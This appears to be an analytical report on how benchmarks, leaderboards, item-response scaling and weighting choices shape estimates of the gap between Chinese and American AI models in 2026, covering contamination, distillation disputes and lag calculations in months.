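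Testers can also look for memorised answers directly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an automated search for them. GPT-5 received each task's number, description, official fix and marking tests, then questioned another model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model labelled how much the other model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and staff reviewed the published examples.

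All three models examined (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) had memorised some of the test. Opus 4.5 reproduced word for word a programmer's comment from one fix. Given only a task's number, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the marking tests required a setting that the task never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from the software's release notes.

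Another reason OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark was that some of its tasks were flawed. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59 per cent, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are therefore flawed, and a model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84 per cent. In CAISI's July results, Opus 4.8 scored 87 per cent and Mythos Preview 90. They could have exceeded 84 per cent by remembering fixes from their training data, but CAISI's scoring could also explain the difference, because it counts the share of test cases passed and can give credit for a partly solved task.

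OpenAI's search covered no Chinese models, so contamination of this benchmark is well documented for three American developers but hasn't been measured for the Chinese ones, who had access to the same public code. An evaluator could run the same search on V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 at moderate cost. With open weights, the evaluator could also measure the probability the model assigns to each official fix, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM8k.

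OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's search found some contamination in that benchmark too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. If Chinese models had kept close on the older test only because of memorised answers, they should have fallen behind on SWE-bench Pro. In DeepSeek's table, Kimi K2.6 scores 58.6 per cent on it and GLM-5.1 scores 58.4, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 57.7 and Opus 4.6 at 57.3. These scores weaken the case that contamination explains the Chinese models' results, but they come from a developer's report, and they don't rule out practice because anyone can practise on the benchmark's public tasks.

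### Choosing the best of many scores

Arena's ratings have no answer key to memorise, but developers have found other ways to raise them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Arena had allowed a few developers to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

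Choosing the best score from many versions of a model raises its rating even if all the versions are equally good. If each of 27 ratings has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will average about 20 points above the model's true level. That is about half of the 39-point American lead on Arena in March 2026. New votes would gradually correct the error, but most news reports appear at launch.

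Developers also learned from Arena's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the votes and requests, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Singh and colleagues trained a model with varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of similar requests. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer with models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome.

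Leading Chinese models were mostly open-weight in that period, so unequal access to data probably favoured the American companies. Arena may have changed its practices since, and anyone quoting its current ratings should check whether it has. Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, for example three.

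### Private tests run by one contestant's government

Private tests protect against memorised answers, but outsiders cannot check them. CAISI, a US government body, wrote PortBench, keeps its tasks secret and marks the answers. If the tasks happened to favour the programming languages that American developers train on most, or the marking software mishandled one model's output, outsiders could not find out.

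Published criticism of CAISI's evaluation has been less specific. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and pointed out that the gap on Artificial Analysis's index had stayed roughly constant, while CAISI's chart showed it widening. This difference is a good reason to doubt the trend in CAISI's chart, but it does not show whether PortBench is sound.

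CAISI says it committed to its whole set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. This answers the charge of cherry-picking if people believe it. Publishing a dated copy of the list would make the claim easier to believe next time. Committing in advance does not address the worry about faulty or slanted tasks. CAISI was less careful in presenting its results. The chart comparing them with DeepSeek's shows only tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lagged, and omits the near-ties in mathematics. This does not affect the eight-month estimate, which uses the whole suite.

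The estimate also depends little on PortBench. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains and to the benchmarks within each, so PortBench accounts for at most a tenth of the total. Objections to PortBench would not explain why V4 Pro also trailed on ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation wrote, and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

PortBench is less private for the American models than for the Chinese ones, because the cloud services that run the American models receive every task. There is no evidence that an American developer has trained on the tasks, but CAISI could reassure critics by publishing the terms under which those services handle its data.

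The best solution would be for a custodian that neither government controls, such as an institute in a third country, to hold the tasks and run both countries' models on them. Until one exists, CAISI could publish a digital fingerprint of each test before using it and release the tasks once it retires them. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered the tasks before their release. Anyone could then run V4 Pro on them, because its weights are public and do not change. Developers may have withdrawn the American models by then, so CAISI should also release those models' answers. CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench, which will help people judge whether the design is fair but will not let them verify the scores.

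### The distillation allegations

Distillation is a standard technique, and much of it is uncontroversial. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one. The dispute is about Chinese developers training on American models' outputs without permission. Lawfare reports that Anthropic complained in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had conducted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 accounts.

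The most detailed official accusation of distillation is a joint advisory published in September by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the "core" of their development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, partly through resellers that hid who was sending the requests. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

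The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That cannot be right as written, because R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The volume of text is also a poor guide to its effect. Ten billion tokens would be only 0.03 per cent of the 33 trillion used to pretrain V4 Pro, but small sets of good examples can matter much more in later training. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a Chinese university team that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for training a large Qwen model.

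A White House memo in April, quoted by Defense One (2026), alleged that models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable "on select benchmarks". If that is true, public benchmarks overstate how close Chinese models are to American ones, even when the models have not memorised any answers.

Kimi K3 is the best-known example of this idea. It ranked near the top of general indexes in July but scored less than half as high as the leading American models on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggested that this was because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill. CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models with those filters off, which revealed abilities that no outside developer could easily have copied.

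Other explanations also fit. K3 also fell short of an older American model on FrontierMath, and Anthropic has no comparable reason to block mathematics. Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking. Within a month of K3's launch, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits without help. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too, so either it got round the filters or it developed the skill in another way. A better test would cover many skills and check whether Chinese models are consistently weaker at those that American services block than at equally difficult ones that they allow.

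### How much distillation explains

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. The foreign ministry also dismissed the advisory, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). A US official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese regulators defended the technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

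Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accepts that distillation can bring a model close to its teacher on specific tasks, but argues that a developer cannot use it to copy a network's design or efficiency. DeepSeek's methods for handling long texts efficiently are an example of work that distillation cannot copy. The argument is sound, but it concerns a model's efficiency more than its scores. The paper's example of American copying is weaker, because the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 from weights that Moonshot had published for others to use.

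The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The US official said that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In Interconnects, Lambert judged that it had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree", because he thought the model's quality showed that its developer was solving the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. Lambert has visited Moonshot and knows the field well, but nobody can tell from a high score alone how a developer achieved it. He also points out that a distilled model can outperform its teacher.

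A developer could measure the effect by training the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, and comparing the results on public and held-out tests. Outsiders cannot do this for a model the size of K3. They can watch whether Chinese models fall further behind as American companies get better at blocking distillation, for instance by subtly altering their answers to suspicious accounts, as the advisory recommends. A wider gap would support Washington's view, but evaluators would first have to rule out other causes, such as tighter chip controls. Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, which will make the two effects harder to separate.

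## Combining many tests into one score

In May 2026, CAISI had results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests and for GPT-5.4 mini on eight of them. V4 Pro equalled or beat GPT-5.4 mini on all eight. But its plain average was lower, at 72.1 per cent against 72.8, because it included a score of 46 on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test missing from GPT-5.4 mini's average. On the eight shared tests, V4 Pro averaged 75.4 per cent.

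Comparing models only on shared tests solves this problem for two models. It works badly for a chart covering several years, because testers drop tests once they are saturated and rarely run old models on new ones. To put all the models on one scale, evaluators have to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability together.

### From odds to a scale of ability

CAISI borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory (IRT), which can compare students who sat different exams. It uses the simplest version, which gives each AI model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. The method assumes that a model's odds of solving a task equal the model's strength divided by the task's hardness. If *p* is the chance of success, θ the logarithm of strength and δ the logarithm of hardness, then:

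ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θ − δ

Solving for *p* gives the logistic function:

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. If two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds of solving it is *e*^(θ₁ − θ₂). The difficulty cancels out, so a given gap in ability means the same ratio of odds on every task, including tasks that one of the models never attempted.

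To fit the scale, the evaluator records which tasks each model solved, then uses a computer to search for the model abilities and task difficulties that make those results most probable. At the best fit, each model's expected score on the tasks it attempted equals its actual score. The method therefore ranks models that took the same tests exactly as a weighted average would. The only difference is that it adjusts for difficulty when models took different tests.

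CAISI fitted its May scale to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, some of them older. It gave equal weight to the five domains and to the benchmarks within each domain. This keeps the benchmarks with the most tasks from dominating the score, but it also makes each task on a small benchmark count for much more. If the scale used only the nine tests in CAISI's May results, one OTIS-AIME problem would count about 11 times as much as one SWE-Bench Verified task.

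Adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so only differences between scores mean anything. CAISI sets 400 points equal to a tenfold change in odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task 50 per cent of the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, or about 93 per cent. If V4 Pro solves a task 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61 per cent of the time.

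Each score has a 95 per cent margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points. GPT-5.5's lead is then between 420 and 500 points, its odds are between 11 and 18 times V4 Pro's, and the 93 per cent becomes a range of 92 to 95. These ranges do not account for how the scores might differ if CAISI had chosen other tests.

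The 14-fold ratio applies to single tasks, and the ratio for a whole test is usually much smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent and V4 Pro 46, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only 4.4 times V4 Pro's. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can explain this. Suppose V4 Pro solves half of a test's tasks 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, for a score of 50. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99 and 61 per cent of the time and score 80, so its odds on the whole test would be only about four times V4 Pro's.

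### The Epoch, Artificial Analysis and Arena scores

| Score | What goes into it | How it copes with missing results | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Results on individual tasks | Estimates the difficulty of each task | Strength across five domains, including hacking |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores on whole benchmarks | Estimates the difficulty of each benchmark | Strength in subjects with many benchmarks |
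| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Scores on nine tests | Uses one common set of tests | Mostly work done by agents |
| Arena | Users' votes between two answers | Links models through shared opponents | Answers that users like |

Epoch AI works with whole-benchmark scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method in a paper that Google DeepMind funded. The formula resembles CAISI's but adds a slope, α, for each benchmark:

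expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^−α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model has to gain about 13 points on Epoch's index to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points on WeirdML.

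The same gap on Epoch's index therefore corresponds to different gaps in expected score on different benchmarks. In December 2025, Epoch AI put GPT-5.2 at 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.6. With the slopes above, the formula gives them expected scores of 80 and 46 per cent on ARC-AGI, and 63 and 48 per cent on WeirdML.

Epoch does not assign weights to subjects, so a subject with more benchmarks counts for more. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Many of Epoch's scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds, whereas CAISI controls the scaffold and token budget itself.

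Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average, which is reasonable when every model takes the same tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score in the current version. Tasks done by agents make up about 60 per cent of the total. The largest weights, 15 per cent each, go to AA-Briefcase, the coding test FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and the general-knowledge test AA-Omniscience.

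AA-Briefcase produces a rating like a chess player's, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. Some of the other tests are small, including one with 40 physics problems and two with 66 and 70 agent tasks. If a model scores around 50 per cent on every test, the limited number of questions gives its index score a standard error of about 1.5 points, excluding any error in AA-Briefcase, so a lead of one or two points could easily be luck.

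Arena's ratings use the same logistic curve as CAISI's scale, with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400)

On Arena, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of winning a vote, rather than of solving a task. *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a rating of 1,567 and GLM-5 a rating of 1,449 on Arena's coding leaderboard. By the formula, voters would choose Claude about twice as often as GLM-5. An error that voters do not notice does not lower a model's rating. The mix of subjects depends on what visitors ask. Unlike a fixed test, Arena cannot become saturated as long as voters can tell the leading models apart.

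### Whether ability is one quantity

A single ability score can hide large differences in how well a model does on different tests. Ji and Pedone reported in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's leaderboard for front-end code. In the same month, it scored well below the leading American models on ExploitBench. A combined score would fall somewhere between these results, depending on how many tests of each kind the evaluator includes.

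CAISI's May results show a milder version of the same problem. V4 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests (all three mathematics tests and FrontierScience), even though it is 199 points lower on CAISI's scale and so should do worse on every test, apart from chance. But GPT-5.4 mini scored within a few points of V4 Pro on nearly all the tests they shared. This pattern may therefore be usual for models somewhat below the frontier, whichever country they come from, since mathematics tests are the most saturated.

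Ho and colleagues found clearer signs of specialisation between American companies. Given their overall ability, Claude models did better than expected on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The paper cites an analysis of much the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, in which two quantities explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general ability, and the second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", was strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

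The single scale still predicts most results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation between models. This supports using one number to track broad trends over several years, when differences in ability are large, but is weaker support for ranking two leading models with different strengths.

An evaluator can check whether Chinese models share a pattern of strengths and weaknesses by fitting one scale to all models, then averaging the difference between the Chinese models' actual and expected scores in each domain. If they fell short by ten points in cybersecurity and exceeded expectations by five in mathematics, the overall score would overstate their cybersecurity ability and understate their mathematics ability. In that case, the evaluator should publish separate scores for each domain, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2 in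 July by fitting a second scale to the cyber tests alone.

Fitting the scale to few models also causes problems. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmark data usually contain fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human exams for which psychologists developed IRT. Models' abilities may also fall into clusters. With 35 models, the standard error of a single task's difficulty on CAISI's scale is at least 59 points, even if every model has a 50% chance of solving the task. These errors largely average out over hundreds of tasks, but less so on a test with 30.

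### Missing results and single tests

In a large comparison, most pairs of model and benchmark have no score. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes such gaps as "missing-by-design", because which benchmarks a model has scores for depends partly on when it came out and how capable it is. A method that treats the gaps as random can therefore produce wrong results.

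A model with few useful scores has a wide margin of error. In Epoch's December data, Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max both scored about 145. Kimi's range was 143 to 147, but Qwen's was 140 to 153, which stretches from roughly the level of DeepSeek-R1 to above that of GPT-5.2. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, because a model's ability is hard to estimate precisely from scores near the extremes.

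CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking exercises in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used item response theory (IRT) to estimate its score on the full set. The usual procedure is to estimate each exercise's difficulty from other models' results and V4 Pro's ability from the exercises it attempted, then calculate its chance of solving each remaining exercise and add up those chances. Unlike scaling up the raw score, this corrects the estimate if the attempted exercises are easier than the rest.

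The 32 per cent estimate is still less certain than a full result. If V4 Pro had attempted 100 exercises, the margin of error would be about 9 points, compared with 5 for all 285. CAISI's tables give neither the size of the subset nor a margin for this score. An evaluator who treated the estimated answers as real in the fit would also make the overall margin too narrow.

Estimating a model's score in a whole domain from its results in other domains would be much riskier. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, so an evaluator with only those results would have expected it to at least match Opus 4.6's 46 per cent on the hacking exercises. V4 Pro's estimated score, based on the exercises it attempted, was 14 points lower than Opus 4.6's.

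UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because K3's score is based on ExploitBench alone. A margin calculated only from ExploitBench's 41 tasks would account for luck on those tasks, but not for the possibility that K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking.

CAISI's July results show how large that second error can be. When scores are converted into odds and then into points on CAISI's scale, Claude Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by about 115 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by about 40 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Claude Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by about 140 points on ExploitBench and 65 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. K3's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond could therefore have moved its overall estimate a long way. Its place between GLM-5.2 and the best American models is more secure, because a separate test, the simulated network attack,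 put the models in the same order.

### How the weights change the result

CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not give results under other weights, though the agency has promised a fuller account of its method. Readers can make a rough check from the published scores. The table shows two American models' average leads over V4 Pro, in percentage points, under different weights.

| Weights | GPT-5.5's lead | Claude Opus 4.6's lead |
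|---|---|---|
| Five domains equally, as CAISI does | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| Nine benchmarks equally | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Four domains equally, without cyber | 15.3 | 6.1 |
| Four domains equally, without abstract reasoning | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| Four domains equally, without mathematics | 24.5 | 10.3 |
| Half on cyber, the rest shared equally | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| 40% each on mathematics and science, the rest shared equally | 9.2 | 1.5 |

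GPT-5.5 leads in all five domains, so no choice of domain weights can put V4 Pro ahead of it. V4 Pro would overtake Opus 4.6 only if mathematics and science together made up about 90 per cent of the total weight. The order of the three models is therefore secure on these tests, but GPT-5.5's lead can triple depending on the weights. Even switching between two apparently neutral methods, counting domains equally and counting benchmarks equally, changes the lead by more than five points, because mathematics has three of the nine benchmarks.

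The case in the fourth row may have actually occurred. CAISI's July results include no abstract-reasoning test, and its July scale used 15 benchmarks, down from 16 in May. If CAISI dropped that domain from the scale, the measured gap between the countries could have narrowed from May to July without any change in the models. CAISI could rule this out by publishing the July scale with and without ARC-AGI-2.

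A June change to the Artificial Analysis index shows how such choices affect real scores. Artificial Analysis replaced three tests with harder versions, removed a saturated one and gave more weight to agent tasks. Under the old index, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 in April. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which reproduces the old rankings from 7 June, lists GPT-5.5 at 60.2 and V4 Pro at 51.5. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) published new scores of 55 for GPT-5.5, 44 for V4 Pro and 43 for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5's lead grew from about 9 points to 11 over V4 Pro, and from about 6 to 12 over Kimi K2.6.

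Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 points in October to 46 or 47 in December, probably because version 5.0 of the index replaced several tests around the end of October. Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher who keeps copies of the scores, still had the previous version on 24 October, the day after K3.1 Pro's release.

Weights also determine whether some changes count as progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 answered 46 per cent of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, compared with 33 per cent for K2.6. But K3's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should decline to answer, was also higher, at 51 per cent compared with 39. The index then gave accuracy 8 per cent of the total weight and avoiding hallucination 4 per cent, so the two changes together added about 0.6 points to K3's score. If those two weights were swapped, as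 a hospital might well prefer, K3 would have lost about 0.4 points.

Published sensitivity tests are somewhat reassuring about broad trends. Ho and colleagues refitted their scale 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The typical rate of progress was 0.54 of their units a year, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks, and 95 per cent of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks those developers do not report. Models scored slightly higher on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

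*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, replaced Epoch's index with Arena's ratings and then with Artificial Analysis's scores. Its main findings did not change direction, although Artificial Analysis had scores for the models in only 55 per cent of the papers. Neither study tested whether changing the benchmarks changes the size of the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch could test this by repeating the 100 refits and recording the gap each time.

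## Turning scores into a gap in months or per cent

Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The best American model on Arena's leaderboard then had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 per cent of 1,464. The percentage has no meaning, though, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction about which model would win a vote, and the lead would fall to 1.6 per cent. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 per cent.

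Under Arena's formula, the American model's 39-point lead implies that voters prefer it in 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 per cent, of votes between the two. This percentage is the same wherever Arena sets the zero point of its scale.

Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 9 per cent in May 2026, 6 per cent in June and 3 per cent in October. The meaning of this fall depends on the scores used to calculate the percentages. On a scale like Arena's, 9 per cent of 1,500 is 135 points, so the leader would win 69 per cent of votes. A 3 per cent gap is 45 points, so the leader would win 56 per cent. The 9 and 3 per cent figures would change if the scale's zero moved.

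A benchmark that counts solved tasks has a real zero, but percentage gaps can still mislead. If the leader solves 90 per cent of the tasks, a model 3 per cent behind solves 87.3 per cent and fails 27 per cent more tasks than the leader. If the leader solves 40 per cent, a model 3 per cent behind fails only 2 per cent more. Changing the tests can also change the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 5 per cent behind the top model on Artificial Analysis's index in October and about 20 per cent behind in December, after Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests and new American models had come out.

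Comparisons over time can also mix units. The American leads of 17.5 to 31.6 in 2023 were in percentage points on ordinary benchmarks, while Stanford's 2.7 per cent is a percentage of an Arena rating, so comparing them does not show how much the gap has shrunk.

### From scores to months

Evaluators calculate a lag in months in three ways. The simplest is to find the newest American model that the Chinese model equals and count the months between their release dates. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, similar to GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, which gives a lag of about eight and a half months. This calculation is easy to check, but the result depends on which American models the evaluator tested and how close two scores must be to count as equal.

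Epoch AI repeats the match for every day. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and measures how long it has been since the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Averaging these daily lags from 2023 to late 2025 gave its figure of seven months. The lag grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops, so a chart of it has a sawtooth shape.

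The third method fits a straight line through the scores of each country's frontier models and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI's chart does this. For a single Chinese model with score *S*, released on date *T*, the evaluator needs only the American line, *a* + *bt*:

lag = *T* − (*S* − *a*)/*b*

The second term is the date on which the American line reached the Chinese model's score. A trend line smooths out irregular release dates, but it assumes steady progress and can match a Chinese model to a point on the line that corresponds to no actual American system.

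Even when comparing the same two models, the gap in months can depend on the date from which it is counted. In Epoch's data from late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scores 145.26, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March, scores 144.03. Counting from Gemini's release gives a gap of four months. But Gemini remained the American leader until OpenAI released o3, which scores 146.76, on 16 April. Counting from the day before, the last day on which the leading American model scored no higher than Qwen, gives 3.3 months.

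The choice of starting date matters more when the frontier moves in large steps. In Epoch's later scores, DeepSeek-R1 has 139.7, about halfway between o1-mini (136.6), released in September 2024, and o1 (142.7), released that December. R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-mini and 1.1 months after o1. Epoch's description of its method suggests counting from o1, but its published minimum of four months fits a count from o1-mini. Reports that give a lag should state which date they count from.

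Different methods can give widely different estimates of the gap for a single recent model, such as Kimi K3. Epoch AI used scores from 1 September 2026 to estimate that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. K3 scores 157.3 on that version of the index.

| Rule for Kimi K3, released 16 July 2026 | Counts from | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
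| Newest American record-holder it had passed | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 5.3 |
| First American record-holder more than one point better | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 |
| The same, but treating GPT-5.4 Pro's lead of 1.2 points as a tie | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 2.8 |
| American trend line | 10 February | 5.1 |

All four figures come from the same scores. K3's score has a 90 per cent range of 154.7 to 159.7, which adds more uncertainty. The American trend line passed those levels in early December and mid-April, so the lag of 5.1 months could be anything from 3.1 to 7.3 months. The data are not precise enough for a headline to give the gap to the nearest month.

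### An eight-point gap in months

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points between January and May 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 7 to 11. Using matching, it estimated the lag at four months. At a rate of 14 points a year, however, an eight-point gap equals almost seven months. All the record-setting open-weight models in that period were Chinese, so the discrepancy also matters for comparisons between the two countries.

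The seven-month figure combines an eight-point gap from one version of the index with a trend of 14 points a year from a later version. GPT-5 scores 150 in both, but GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 in the earlier version and 161.7 in the later one. In the later version, the average gap for the same months is about 9.2 points, or 7.9 months at 14 points a year. In the earlier version, the frontier rose by only about 12 points a year between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so eight points take about eight months. Epoch compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

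The rest of the difference comes mainly from Epoch's rule for a match. Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This avoids treating a lead that could be luck as real, but it also means a model can count as having caught up when it is probably still worse. A model with few results can even "catch up" with a newer rival just because its own score is less certain. Someone deciding how long defenders have to prepare might want the four-month figure as a cautious assumption, but the six months Epoch gets with its stricter rule better describes how long open models actually took to draw level.

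### The published estimates

The most recent estimates of the lag range from roughly three to five months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, a new American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Five days later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four and five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

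The lowest estimates appeared in the week after Kimi K3's launch in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model's results with earlier estimates of a six-to-12-month gap. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, judged that China had caught up.

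Other estimates fall in between. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its figure from a Mozilla report. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to put open models four to eight months behind, after the gap had narrowed for two years.

| Date of estimate | Evaluator | What it compared | Gap | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Figures cited by The Next Web | Major benchmarks | 17.5–31.6 percentage points | Score differences |
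| February 2025 | Arena | R1 and o1 | 5 rating points | Users' votes |
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Open models, hacking | 6–10 months | Matching |
| September 2025 | NIST | DeepSeek's models | Behind, no figure in months | CAISI's tests |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since 2023 | 3 months on average | Matching |
| November 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind, no figure in months | CAISI's tests |
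| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Best model of each country | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Daily matching |
| Undated | AISI | Open and closed models | 4–8 months | Others' data |
| March 2026 | Stanford | Best model of each country | 2.7% (39 rating points) | Arena's ratings |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | Its own V4 Pro, reasoning | 3–6 months | Developer's assessment |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Trend lines and matching |
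| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Daily matching |
| May, June, October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and American models | 9%, 6%, 3% | Percentages |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2 (6 months); 4 months on hacking | Matching |
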